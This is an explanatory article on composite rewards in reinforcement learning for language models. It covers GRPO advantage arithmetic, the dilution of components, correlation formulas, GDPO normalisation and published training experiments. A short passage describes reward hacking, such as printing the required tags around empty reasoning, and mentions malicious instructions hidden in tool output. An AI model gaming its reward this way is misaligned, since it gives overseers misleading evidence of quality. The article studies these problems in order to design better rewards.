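# Composite reward functions: how many reward components can guide a learning system at once

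## What a composite reward is and how it trains a model

A composite reward is a single number that combines several measurements, called components, of how well an AI system has done. Developers use composite rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a language model that answers mathematics problems, the components might measure whether the final answer is right, whether the layout follows the instructions and whether the response stays within a length limit.

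Rewards with many parts were common before anyone used them to train language models. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) studies several simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, in which a program learns to land a spacecraft on a pad. The Lunar Lander reward has nine components: a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, separate penalties for using the main and side engines, and smaller terms for angle, position, velocity and each leg's contact with the ground.

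The usual way to combine the components is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the scores of one response on the n components, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that the designer chooses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this sum as common practice for language models, and the weights are often all equal to one. A component can be a complicated function of the response, so the sum is less restrictive than it looks. But the weights fix how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, a point gained for tidy layout exactly offsets a point lost for correctness, even if the designer would not accept that trade.

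*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes reasoning models whose reward gained components as development went on. The first model, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted components, one for a correct answer and one for placing its reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, the developers added a component equal to the proportion of words in the target language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. A later training stage added scores for helpfulness and safety on general prompts.

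### From a reward to a change in the model

The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training begins by sampling complete responses, called rollouts, from the policy. The reward function then gives each rollout a numerical score.

That number alone does not settle whether the response deserves encouragement. A reward of 1 is a good result on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0, and a poor one where it usually gets 2. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than some baseline. The update then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In its simplest form, which Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, the direction of the update is

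u = A₁∇log π(y₁) + A₂∇log π(y₂) + … + A_G∇log π(y_G)

where y₁ to y_G are the rollouts, A₁ to A_G their advantages, and π(y) the probability that the policy gives to response y. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that response more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, work through the algebra and conclude that the sign of the advantage settles whether a response becomes more or less likely, while its size sets how strongly. In practice all responses share the same parameters, so pushing one up or down also moves others that resemble it.

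Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

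Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G) / (standard deviation of R₁ … R_G)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in response i then receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The full algorithm also limits how far one batch can shift the probabilities, and it often penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model.

Papers calculate the standard deviation differently. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, follow their training software and use the sample standard deviation, which divides the summed squared deviations by G − 1 before taking the square root. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) divides by G instead. For a group of four, dividing by G makes every advantage about 15% larger but doesn't change its sign. The calculations below use G − 1.

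Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, only differences in reward within the group affect the advantages. If all the responses pass a safety check worth one point, every reward and the mean rise by 1, so the advantages don't change. If all the responses have the same total reward, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this happens no matter how many of the responses were wrong.

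### Why designers use several components

The simplest reason to use a composite reward is that people want several things from a model at once. Liu and colleagues list efficiency, safety, coherence and avoiding gender bias among the aims developers now pursue alongside accuracy.

There is also a technical reason, which follows from the empty update just described. On a hard problem the policy may fail every time, and a reward for correctness alone then gives it nothing to learn from. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight (2026)* describes training a driving model that can call software tools. Rewarding tool use only when the final answer was right would give no gradient on the prompts the model could not yet answer, which were the ones where it needed the tools. The developers therefore gave some reward for tool use even without a correct answer. Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO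 Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, also considered the sparsity of rewards when choosing their reward functions.

Other components protect an ability that the main goal might damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes training models to express their uncertainty faithfully. The main component measured faithfulness. The researchers added one for correctness, to preserve task performance, and two for format. They chose the weights so that no unfaithful response could outscore a faithful one. They also tried a penalty for responses with too many sentences, but dropped it after finding no weight at which it helped. Instead, they taught the desired form with worked examples before reinforcement learning.

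### Two meanings of "dense"

Researchers call a reward sparse when it depends only on final success, and dense when it gives more information than that. The extra information can take two unrelated forms.

A reward can be dense in the sense that it distinguishes many degrees of success in a finished response. Adding components does this, as does using a rubric, a list of written criteria against which another model scores the response. But if the scores are combined into one total at the end, GRPO still gives every token in a response the same advantage. The total may rank responses more finely without indicating which part of a response earned the points.

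A reward can also be dense in time, meaning that it is given at several points along the way. *DeepSeekMath* compares rewarding only the end of a solution with rewarding the end of each reasoning step. In the stepwise version, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of one solution receive different credit. Singh and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a solution that sets up a problem correctly but makes an error in its last step. With a single final reward, training penalises the good steps along with the bad one.

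The number of components in a reward doesn't determine how often the reward is given. A checklist of twenty items can be applied only once, at the end, while a reward with a single component, such as the chance of reaching the right answer, can be given at every step.

### Four responses and three rewards

In a small example of how combining components can affect learning, a policy answers one mathematics problem four times. Each response scores 0 or 1 on three components: correctness (the final answer is right), format (the layout follows the instructions) and length (the response stays within the limit). The reward is the sum of the three scores, each with a weight of 1.

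| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The mean of the four sums is 1.25. Responses A, B and D lie 0.25 below it and C lies 0.75 above. The squared deviations add up to 0.75; dividing by 3 gives 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. Dividing each deviation by 0.5 gives the last column.

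The update makes Response A less likely, even though it is the only correct answer, and makes Response C, which is tidy and short but wrong, more likely. If correctness had been the only component, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the same formula would have given A an advantage of +1.5 and the other three −0.5 each.

A's deviation from the average reward is the sum of its deviations on each component. One response in four is correct, so A, which is correct, scores 0.75 above the average on correctness. Half the responses have the right format and half are short enough, so A, which fails on both, scores 0.5 below the average on each. The total is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25. Correctness has full weight and contributes more than either of the other components, but format and length together outweigh it.

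The algorithm is not at fault here. Olaleye and colleagues note that if the weights are meant to apply to the raw scores, then adding the scores before normalising them, as GRPO does, serves the stated goal. With equal weights, a tidy, short, wrong answer scores 2 under that goal and a correct but messy one scores 1. A response that meets all three conditions would still score highest. If the group had included such a response as a fifth member, it would have received the largest advantage, about +1.57, and response A would still have received a negative one, about −0.67. But a policy that seldom solves the problem will produce responses like C far more often than perfect ones, so early training mostly reinforces tidiness.

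Yan and colleagues encountered this conflict in automated theorem proving, where a model writes proofs in the formal language Lean and a program checks them. Their reward added three scores with equal weight. Validity scored +1 for a valid proof and −1 for an invalid one, while brevity and avoiding repetition each scored between −1 and +1. A valid but long and repetitive proof can therefore total about −1, while an invalid but short and varied one can total about +1.

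They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on either the correctness score alone or the full sum, and averaged ten runs of each. On MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, training on the sum shortened the average output by 18%, and the pass rate was 83.2%, compared with 84.8% for correctness alone. On two harder sets, the model trained on the sum solved 59 problems instead of 61, and 24 instead of 27. These losses are small but occurred on all three sets. They are consistent with the arithmetic above but don't prove that it was the cause, since pressure toward brevity might also have left the model too little space to complete some proofs.

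### Present in the reward, absent from the behaviour

A component can therefore be part of a reward and still fail to guide what the model learns. For control tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues define a component's influence as how much the agent's chosen action would change if the component were absent. They describe two ways a component can have little influence. Another component may outweigh it, as format and length outweigh correctness for response A, or its value may be nearly the same whatever the agent does, like a safety check that every response passes. In the second case, the component can make up much of the total reward and have almost no effect on behaviour.

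Dilution occurs when a component loses influence because a designer has added others. Designers therefore have to consider how many components to use, since each addition may bring new guidance but weaken the guidance already there. They can counter dilution by adjusting the weights or by putting the components on a common scale before summing them. They can also use a gate, which is a condition that must hold before another component counts. For example, a gate can allow points for a tidy layout only when the answer is right.

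Dilution differs from reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. For example, a policy hacks a format reward if it learns to print the required tags around empty reasoning. The two can occur together. If training kept favouring responses like C, the total reward would rise while accuracy did not.

A high total reward is thus weak evidence of a good model. When Ghosh and colleagues trained three small models on school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model earned the highest reward, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model was the most accurate. This shows that reward and accuracy could rank models differently, though a comparison between models does not show reward hacking in any one of them. For reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* relied on fixed rules instead of learned reward models, which its developers had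 found open to hacking in large-scale training. They used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to hacking.

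## How many components to include

Adding a component to a reward does not by itself weaken the guidance from the components already there. The aim of training is to raise the average reward over the responses that the policy produces, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises this average fastest, splits up in the same way:

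∇E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ] = ∇E[r₁] + ∇E[r₂] + … + ∇E[rₙ]

E is the average over the policy's responses. If a designer adds a length component to a correctness reward, the expected gradient gains a length term, and the correctness term keeps its size and direction. Dilution of the correctness signal must therefore come from other features of training.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, derive a formula that helps to find them. They consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηR), where R is its reward and η a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they total one. Such an update changes the average of any quality Q by approximately

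η × Cov(Q, R)

The covariance, Cov(Q, R), is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when responses with a high reward also tend to have a high Q. If R is a sum of components, its covariance with Q is the sum of each component's covariance with Q, so a designer can take one component as Q and calculate how much every other component helps or hinders it. In the group of four responses from the previous section, correctness has a covariance of 0.25 with itself, −0.17 with format and −0.17 with length. The total is −0.08, so an update on that group alone makes correct answers rarer.

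### Where dilution comes from

Designers often scale the weights to total one, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many components it has. Each new component then takes weight from the others. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to scientific questions on 5 to 10 weighted criteria and divides the points earned by the points available. If the criteria have equal weights, adding an eleventh to a set of ten reduces each one's share from a tenth to an eleventh. This matters less with GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that all the weights share. It does matter in variants that omit the division, such as Dr. GRPO, which Motwani and colleagues used.

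Dividing by the standard deviation also fixes the overall size of the update, because the advantages in a group then have a standard deviation of 1 whether the reward has one component or fifty. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of the total reward (its standard deviation squared) equals the sum of the components' variances and of the covariances between them. Four independent components of equal variance therefore produce a total with twice the standard deviation of one component, and after the division each contributes half what it would alone. A higher learning rate could restore each component's contribution, but developers limit the size of updates to keep training stable. The GDPO method of Liu and colleagues scales each component separately, adds them, and then rescales the sum across the batch so that it doesn't grow with the number of components.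 Without that last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

Chance causes a further loss, because the algorithm sees only a handful of responses to each prompt. Suppose that one response in a group of four is correct, two have the right format and two are short enough, as before, but that format and length have nothing to do with correctness. The correct response then has an even chance of meeting each of the other two criteria. Its reward differs from the group's mean by 0.75 for correctness, plus or minus 0.5 for format, plus or minus 0.5 for length. This difference still averages 0.75 over many such groups, as the sum rule requires. But in a quarter of the groups the correct response fails on both format and length, its reward falls 0.25 below the mean, and the update makes it less likely. With 24 such irrelevant components instead of two, the correct response falls below the mean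 in 42% of groups. Using more responses and more prompts in each update brings the update closer to its expected direction, but takes more computation.

If responses that do well on one component tend to do badly on another, the two components conflict, and more sampling does not remove the conflict. Hu and colleagues trained tool-using agents with one reward component for completing the user's task and another for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. An agent can resist the attack by avoiding its tools, but then it leaves the task undone.

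In a translation experiment, sampling more responses per prompt worsened the conflict between two rewards. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) rewarded a small model for the accuracy and readability of its translations from English into Japanese. With two responses per prompt, GRPO training produced scores of 0.67 for accuracy and 0.77 for readability. With six, readability rose to 0.87 and accuracy fell to 0.64, below the untrained model's 0.66. A plausible reason is that the larger group gave a more reliable estimate of the summed reward, and readability dominated that sum because its scores varied more.

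### How much of the total one component controls

A component's correlation with the total reward measures its influence on a common scale. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Under GRPO, the advantage is the total reward shifted and rescaled, so a component has the same correlation with the advantage as with the total. The formula of Motwani and colleagues implies that a component with a correlation of 0.2 improves a fifth as fast, per small step, as it would if it were the whole reward.

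Suppose that a reward adds n components with equal weights, that each component has a variance of 1, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The covariance of one component with the total is its own variance plus its covariances with the other n − 1:

Cov(r₁, R) = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

The variance of the total is the sum of these covariances over all n components:

Var(R) = n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

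Corr(r₁, R) = √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Ichihara and colleagues prove a more general version in which each pair of components can have a different correlation. It reduces to 1/√n when the components are uncorrelated. Their proof assumes an infinitely large group, but in a real group the correlation varies by chance from one prompt to the next.

| Number of components | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
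| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

With 4 independent components, each has a correlation of 0.5 with the total reward. With 25, the correlation falls to 0.2. Even mild conflict between components lowers it further. If 4 components all correlate with each other at −0.2, each has a correlation of only 0.32 with the total.

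A system can make as much progress overall even when each component improves more slowly. With 25 independent components, each improves at a fifth of full speed, but all 25 improve at once. This tradeoff may be acceptable if the designer values them equally. The slowdown matters much more when one component, such as correctness, is far more important than the rest.

### Overlap crowds out what is distinctive

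In the table, correlated components seem to be diluted less, but this protection covers only the components that overlap. For example, a reward might sum 25 components, each with a variance of 1, where 24 correlate with each other at 0.5 and the last correlates with none of them. The sum of the 24 has a variance of 24 × (1 + 23 × 0.5) = 300, and the last component brings the total variance to 301. Each of the 24 has a covariance of 12.5 with the total reward, so its correlation with the total is 12.5/√301, or 0.72. The uncorrelated component has a covariance of 1 with the total reward, so its correlation is 1/√301, or 0.058, compared with 0.2 if all 25 were independent.

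In a rubric for medical advice, the 24 might be variations on clarity and completeness, and the odd one might be whether the answer gives a safe dose. The designer could raise the dose criterion's weight, but it would need 12.5 times the weight of each other criterion to match their correlation with the total. Merging the 24 into a single component with a variance of 1 is simpler. The reward then has two uncorrelated parts, and the dose criterion's correlation with the total rises from 0.058 to 0.71, while each of the 24 still has a correlation of 0.51.

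In the extreme case, two components are identical, which doubles that component's weight without anyone having chosen to. Counting length twice in the reward for the four example responses changes their sums to 1, 1, 3 and 2. The advantage of response A, the only correct one, falls from −0.5 to −0.78. Response D, which is short but wrong and badly laid out, now has a positive advantage of 0.26.

Duplicate criteria occur in practice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rubrics in which 11.3% of the criteria are tagged as duplicates and 7.2% as formatting. One of its rewards gives both groups a weight of zero.

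Components can also overlap because one depends on another. Hu and colleagues used a seven-part reward for writing programs. Four parts form a chain: the program has valid syntax, compiles, runs without errors, and passes every test. Each requires the one before it, so a program that earns the last and largest component also earns the other three. The remaining parts of the reward are for the required format, structural similarity to a reference solution, and speed. The overlap helps early in training, when few programs pass the tests but the easier checks still distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

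Hu and colleagues also show that the overlap changes. If p is the share of programs in a group that run and q the share that pass every test, the correlation between the two components is

√(q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)))

In a model trained on just these two components, the share of programs that ran levelled off at between 92% and 96%, while the share that passed rose from about 36% to 54%. With 94% of programs running, the formula gives a correlation of 0.19 at the first overall pass rate and 0.27 at the second. The correlation measured during training also rose. A designer who checks for overlap only before training can therefore miss overlap that develops later.

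### One verdict on many criteria

A designer can also avoid separate scores by showing a judge (a language model that evaluates responses) the whole rubric and asking for one overall verdict. Motwani and colleagues analyse how much information such a verdict gives about any single criterion, and call their result the criterion dilution theorem.

The judge in their analysis compares two responses. Let Δ be the true difference in quality between them on one criterion, such as the originality of a story. If the judge considers originality alone, the probability that it prefers the first response is

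p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe noisy comparisons. Equally original stories give a probability of one half, and the slope β sets how quickly the probability moves away from one half as the difference grows. If the judge weighs K criteria together, originality enters with a weight α, and the other criteria contribute a combined amount Z:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(αΔ + Z)))

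The theorem compares the two verdicts by their Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, here Δ. For a choice between two outcomes, it is the squared rate at which p changes with Δ, divided by p(1 − p). This gives β²p(1 − p) for the separate comparison and α²β²p(1 − p) for the overall one, each with its own p. If p is 1/2 in both comparisons, the overall verdict has α² times as much information as the separate one. With equal weights, α is 1/K, so the overall verdict has 1/K² as much information about originality.

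For stories, Motwani and colleagues used a rubric with 13 criteria. By the theorem, one overall verdict on that rubric carries 1/169 as much information about originality as a comparison on originality alone. But judging every criterion separately takes 13 comparisons, and 13 overall verdicts would together provide 1/13 as much information about each criterion as those separate comparisons do.

The theorem assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the same slope for both kinds of comparison. The 1/K² figure also requires equal weights and comparisons whose outcomes are not nearly certain. The proof holds the other criteria's contribution Z fixed, which makes the overall verdict look more informative than it is in practice, where a learner cannot tell whether originality or something else decided it.

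The assumption of equal slopes has the opposite effect. Averaging K independent differences shrinks the overall difference by a factor of about √K, so a judge with a fixed slope comes closer to guessing. If the judge were √K times as sensitive when comparing whole responses, the ratio would be 1/K instead of 1/K². The direction of the result is therefore more secure than its size, which would have to be measured with real judges.

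Judging each criterion separately also doesn't prevent dilution when the results are summed. Motwani and colleagues combine the results into a weighted sum before each update, so each added criterion still leaves less influence for the others. To counter this, they introduce the criteria one at a time and give the newest criterion half of the weight.

### When many criteria measure the same quality

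The calculations so far treat each component as valuable in itself. Sometimes several criteria are instead imperfect measurements of one underlying quality, in which case adding more of them makes the reward more accurate.

Bhattarai and colleagues derive how much more accurate. They assume that the judge's score on each criterion contains an independent random error with variance τ². The error in the weighted average then has a variance of τ²/M, where M is the effective number of criteria:

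M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective number of criteria, M, equals the actual number. Unequal weights reduce it. A rubric with one criterion of weight 10 and nine of weight 1 has an M of only 3.3, because the judge's error on the heavy criterion makes up most of the total error.

Suppose the quality has a variance of 1 and each criterion's error has a variance of 4, so a single criterion is mostly noise. The average of n criteria then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 4/n) with the quality. That is 0.45 for one criterion, 0.75 for 5, 0.85 for 10 and 0.93 for 25.

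These gains depend on the errors being independent. If a quarter of each error's variance is common to all the criteria, 25 criteria reach a correlation of only 0.69, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.71. A judge that favours long answers could make such a shared error on every rubric item. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors do not average away. In their system, the judge scores all the criteria in one reply, which makes independence harder to assume.

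Extra criteria also break the ties that leave a group without an update. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. Five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow six different totals, so fewer of those groups tie. The update then favours the failed attempts that meet more of the criteria, which is useful only if meeting them leads towards a correct answer.

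The same correlations can therefore occur in a good reward or a bad one. In the earlier example, suppose that the 24 overlapping components correlate because they all measure one quality with independent errors. The total of all 25 then correlates at 0.98 with that quality. This is excellent if the designer wants only that quality, but poor if the remaining component measures correctness or safety. The designer has to decide what each component is for before using the correlations to decide whether to keep it.

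### What happened when researchers added or removed components

Few experiments vary the number of reward components while holding everything else fixed. Liu and colleagues did so by training DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, with either two or three components, under both GRPO and GDPO. Each run lasted 400 steps and used a set of 24,000 programming problems. The two-part reward combined the share of tests passed with a point for staying within a length limit, which the program could earn only by passing all its tests. The three-part reward added a point for code that ran without a compilation or runtime error. The table shows how the results changed, in percent, when they added the third component.

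| Test set | Tests passed, GDPO | Tests passed, GRPO | Programs with errors, GDPO | Programs with errors, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.3 → 67.8 | 67.2 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 18.8 | 25.0 → 20.3 |
| CodeContests | 65.8 → 65.6 | 63.2 → 65.6 | 13.2 → 2.5 | 14.1 → 3.9 |
| Codeforces | 71.2 → 69.4 | 68.1 → 69.5 | 5.6 → 1.8 | 7.0 → 2.5 |
| Taco | 48.4 → 45.1 | 45.1 → 44.4 | 36.2 → 28.0 | 37.7 → 30.0 |

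The new component made errors less common, as intended, on all four test sets under both methods. Its effect on the main goal, the pass rate, depended on the method. Under GDPO the pass rate fell on every set, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points, while under GRPO it rose on three sets and fell slightly on the fourth. On CodeContests under GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell by almost 11 percentage points but the pass rate barely changed, so many more programs ran even though the model solved no more of the tests.

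The share of responses over the length limit rose on three of the four sets under GRPO and on two under GDPO. The published comparison gives one figure per setting and doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 3.3-point loss on Taco is harder to attribute to chance, but the experiment does not establish that dilution caused it.

Under GDPO, as in Yan and colleagues' theorem-proving experiment, the added components had their intended effects but slightly reduced performance on the main objective.

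Removing a component can also do no harm. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model trained to write long research answers using a rubric and auxiliary rewards, including one for citations and one for format. At step 650 the researchers split the training into two runs, one with the citation reward and one without, and continued both to step 1300. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. The model had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps before the split, so it may have already learned all it could from that reward. The researchers lacked the resources to test every combination of the auxiliary rewards.

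Rubric experiments give more support for using a broad range of components. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broad range of criteria scored higher on a set of health conversations than one trained only on the essential criteria. Leaving out the weights, or the criteria that describe common pitfalls, made little difference. The broader rubrics had more criteria but also covered different content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of criteria.

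*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compares a reward for the final answer alone, a single overall rating and a set of yes-or-no criteria. The criteria gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The final-answer reward gave many groups only zeros, and the overall ratings were noisy. These results support using several criteria rather than one score, but they don't show whether 20 would be better than 5.

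*RISE-RL* (2026) trains a policy by showing it some of the criteria it has violated and letting it try again. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, showing 5 violated criteria worked better on two writing benchmarks than showing 1, 10 or all of them. These criteria were in the prompt, not in the reward, so we can infer little from this result about how many components a reward can include.

### A rule for admitting a component

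A designer should add a component only if it gives different scores to responses that the current policy produces, and if the most important component still has a clearly positive correlation with the total reward after the addition. The designer can check both conditions before training by sampling several responses to each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them on every component, including the candidate.

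A candidate component that gives nearly every response the same score leaves the system almost nothing to learn from it at that stage. The format reward in *DR Tulu* reached its maximum early and contributed little afterwards. *RuACT* (2026) tests this condition directly. Its method generates new, narrower criteria during training and adds only those that score the current responses differently. Without this filter, the average score fell from 47.14% to 46.75%. The difference is small, but it suggests that uninformative criteria do not help.

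A candidate component that closely tracks an existing one needs a reason to be included. If both are noisy measurements of the same quality, the designer can average them and give the average the weight of one component. If the existing component is already reliable, adding the candidate mostly increases that component's effective weight, so the designer can leave it out.

The last check is to calculate the correlation between the most important component and the total, with and without the candidate, using covariances averaged over all the sampled groups. No experiment has established a safe minimum for this correlation. In the group of four responses, adding format and length lowered the correlation between correctness and the total from 1 to −0.33. A value that low can occur by chance in one group of four, but if it persisted over hundreds of prompts, the designer would need to reduce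 the weights of format and length, make them conditional on a correct answer, or leave them out.

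## Putting the components on a common scale

Reward components use different scales. In a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the format score is 0 or 1, while the correctness score runs from −3 to 3. GRPO adds the raw scores and normalises only the total. The component whose scores vary most within a group of responses then tends to have the most influence, whatever weight the designer gave it. Adding the scores first also discards information about how the responses differ, so groups with different scores can receive the same advantages.

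### The widest spread dominates

Rewriting GRPO's advantage formula shows where a component's influence comes from. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of component k within a group and σ_R that of the total reward. Let zₖ be a response's normalised score on component k, which is its distance from the group's mean in units of σₖ. Then

A = (w₁σ₁z₁ + w₂σ₂z₂ + … + wₙσₙzₙ) / σ_R

Each component has an effective weight of wₖσₖ/σ_R. The designer chooses wₖ, but σₖ depends on the component's units and on how much the current responses vary. Suppose half the responses in a tool-calling group are perfect on both components and the other half fail completely on both. With equal nominal weights, correctness then has six times the effective weight of format because its standard deviation is six times as large.

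*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured an imbalance of this kind. The study trained models to reason without an answer key, using two rewards computed from the model's own output. One is the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer, which lies between 0 and 1. The other, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every possible next token as equally likely, and its scale depends on the size of the vocabulary. Adding the two rewards before normalising made self-certainty dominate the gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy was lower than when each reward was normalised first.

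### The same advantages for different groups

Liu and colleagues illustrate the loss of information with two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two components, so that each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2.

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same two scores for any pair of unequal totals. If the totals are a and b, with b the larger, each lies (b − a)/2 from the mean, and the sample standard deviation is (b − a)/√2. The gap b − a cancels, which leaves ±1/√2, or about ±0.71. Liu and colleagues argue that a response should produce a stronger update when it meets both criteria and the other meets neither than when it is ahead on only one. A single graded score would lose the size of the gap in the same way, but the loss matters more with several components,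 because a large gap can mean that they all favour the same response.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of −0.5 and +0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1 and +1. However, Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages possible as the number of responses or components grows, and found that omitting the division adds only a few. The components also remain in different units.

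Information can also disappear within a group. In the example with four responses, A, B and D tie even though each meets a different criterion. The tie is a problem only if the designer values those criteria differently.

### Normalising each component before adding

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), changes the order of the calculation. It first normalises each component separately within the group of responses to one prompt:

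zₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

It then applies the weights and adds:

S = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Finally, it normalises these sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many prompts:

A = (S − batch mean of S) / (batch standard deviation of S)

Because the sums in each group already average zero, the last step mainly divides every sum in the batch by the same number. This keeps the updates from growing as a designer adds components, while preserving the order of the responses within each group and letting groups keep different spreads. With two responses and two components, if the totals are 0 and 1, the responses differ on one component and their sums are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the responses differ on both components and their sums are −1.41 and +1.41, so the second group produces an update twice as strong.

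GDPO does not recover every distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO produces no update, and they state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. But the normalised scores are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 on the first component and −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15 on the second, which cancel exactly. This happens whenever two equally weighted components give equal totals, because one component rises by as much as the other falls. With equal weights, GDPO can therefore break such a tie only when there are at least three components.

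The weights in GRPO set how much a raw point on one component counts relative to a raw point on another. In GDPO they also set how much components count relative to each other, but per standard deviation, and the standard deviations differ from one prompt to the next. Olaleye and colleagues show that, if the standard deviations are treated as fixed, GDPO improves a weighted sum of the raw rewards in which component k has a weight of wₖ/σₖ on each prompt. A component therefore gains weight on prompts where the responses differ little on it.

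### The four responses again

The table below applies GDPO to the four example responses, with all weights equal to 1. It omits the final division, which would not change the order of the responses or the signs of their sums.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | GDPO sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.50 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| B | −0.50 | +0.87 | −0.87 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
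| C | −0.50 | +0.87 | +0.87 | +1.23 | +1.50 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.87 | +0.87 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Response A, the only correct one, now ranks above B and D. Because only one response in four is correct, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.50, compared with 0.58 for format and length, which half the responses satisfy. Dividing by the smaller number gives correctness slightly more weight. But A's sum is still negative, and C, which is well formatted and short but wrong, is still reinforced the most.

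The advantage of a rare success grows with the size of the group. Suppose that only one response in 16 is correct, that it fails the format and length checks, and that half the group passes each check. GRPO would still make the correct response slightly less likely, because its total reward is 0.06 below the group mean. Under GDPO, it scores +3.75 on correctness and −0.97 on each of the other two components, for a sum of +1.81. A wrong answer that passes both checks has a slightly lower sum of +1.69.

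GDPO puts the components on a common scale, but it doesn't set priorities among them. If only one response in the group had the right format and half were correct, format would gain the same extra weight. The extra weight on correctness also fades as the policy learns to solve the problem, and it is gone when half the responses are right.

### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to use software tools. The training set had 4,000 questions, each paired with the correct tool calls. The correctness reward compares the tool names, parameter names and parameter values in a response with the correct ones. The format reward checks that all the required fields appear in the right order. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the model generated four responses per question. The table gives averages over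 five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
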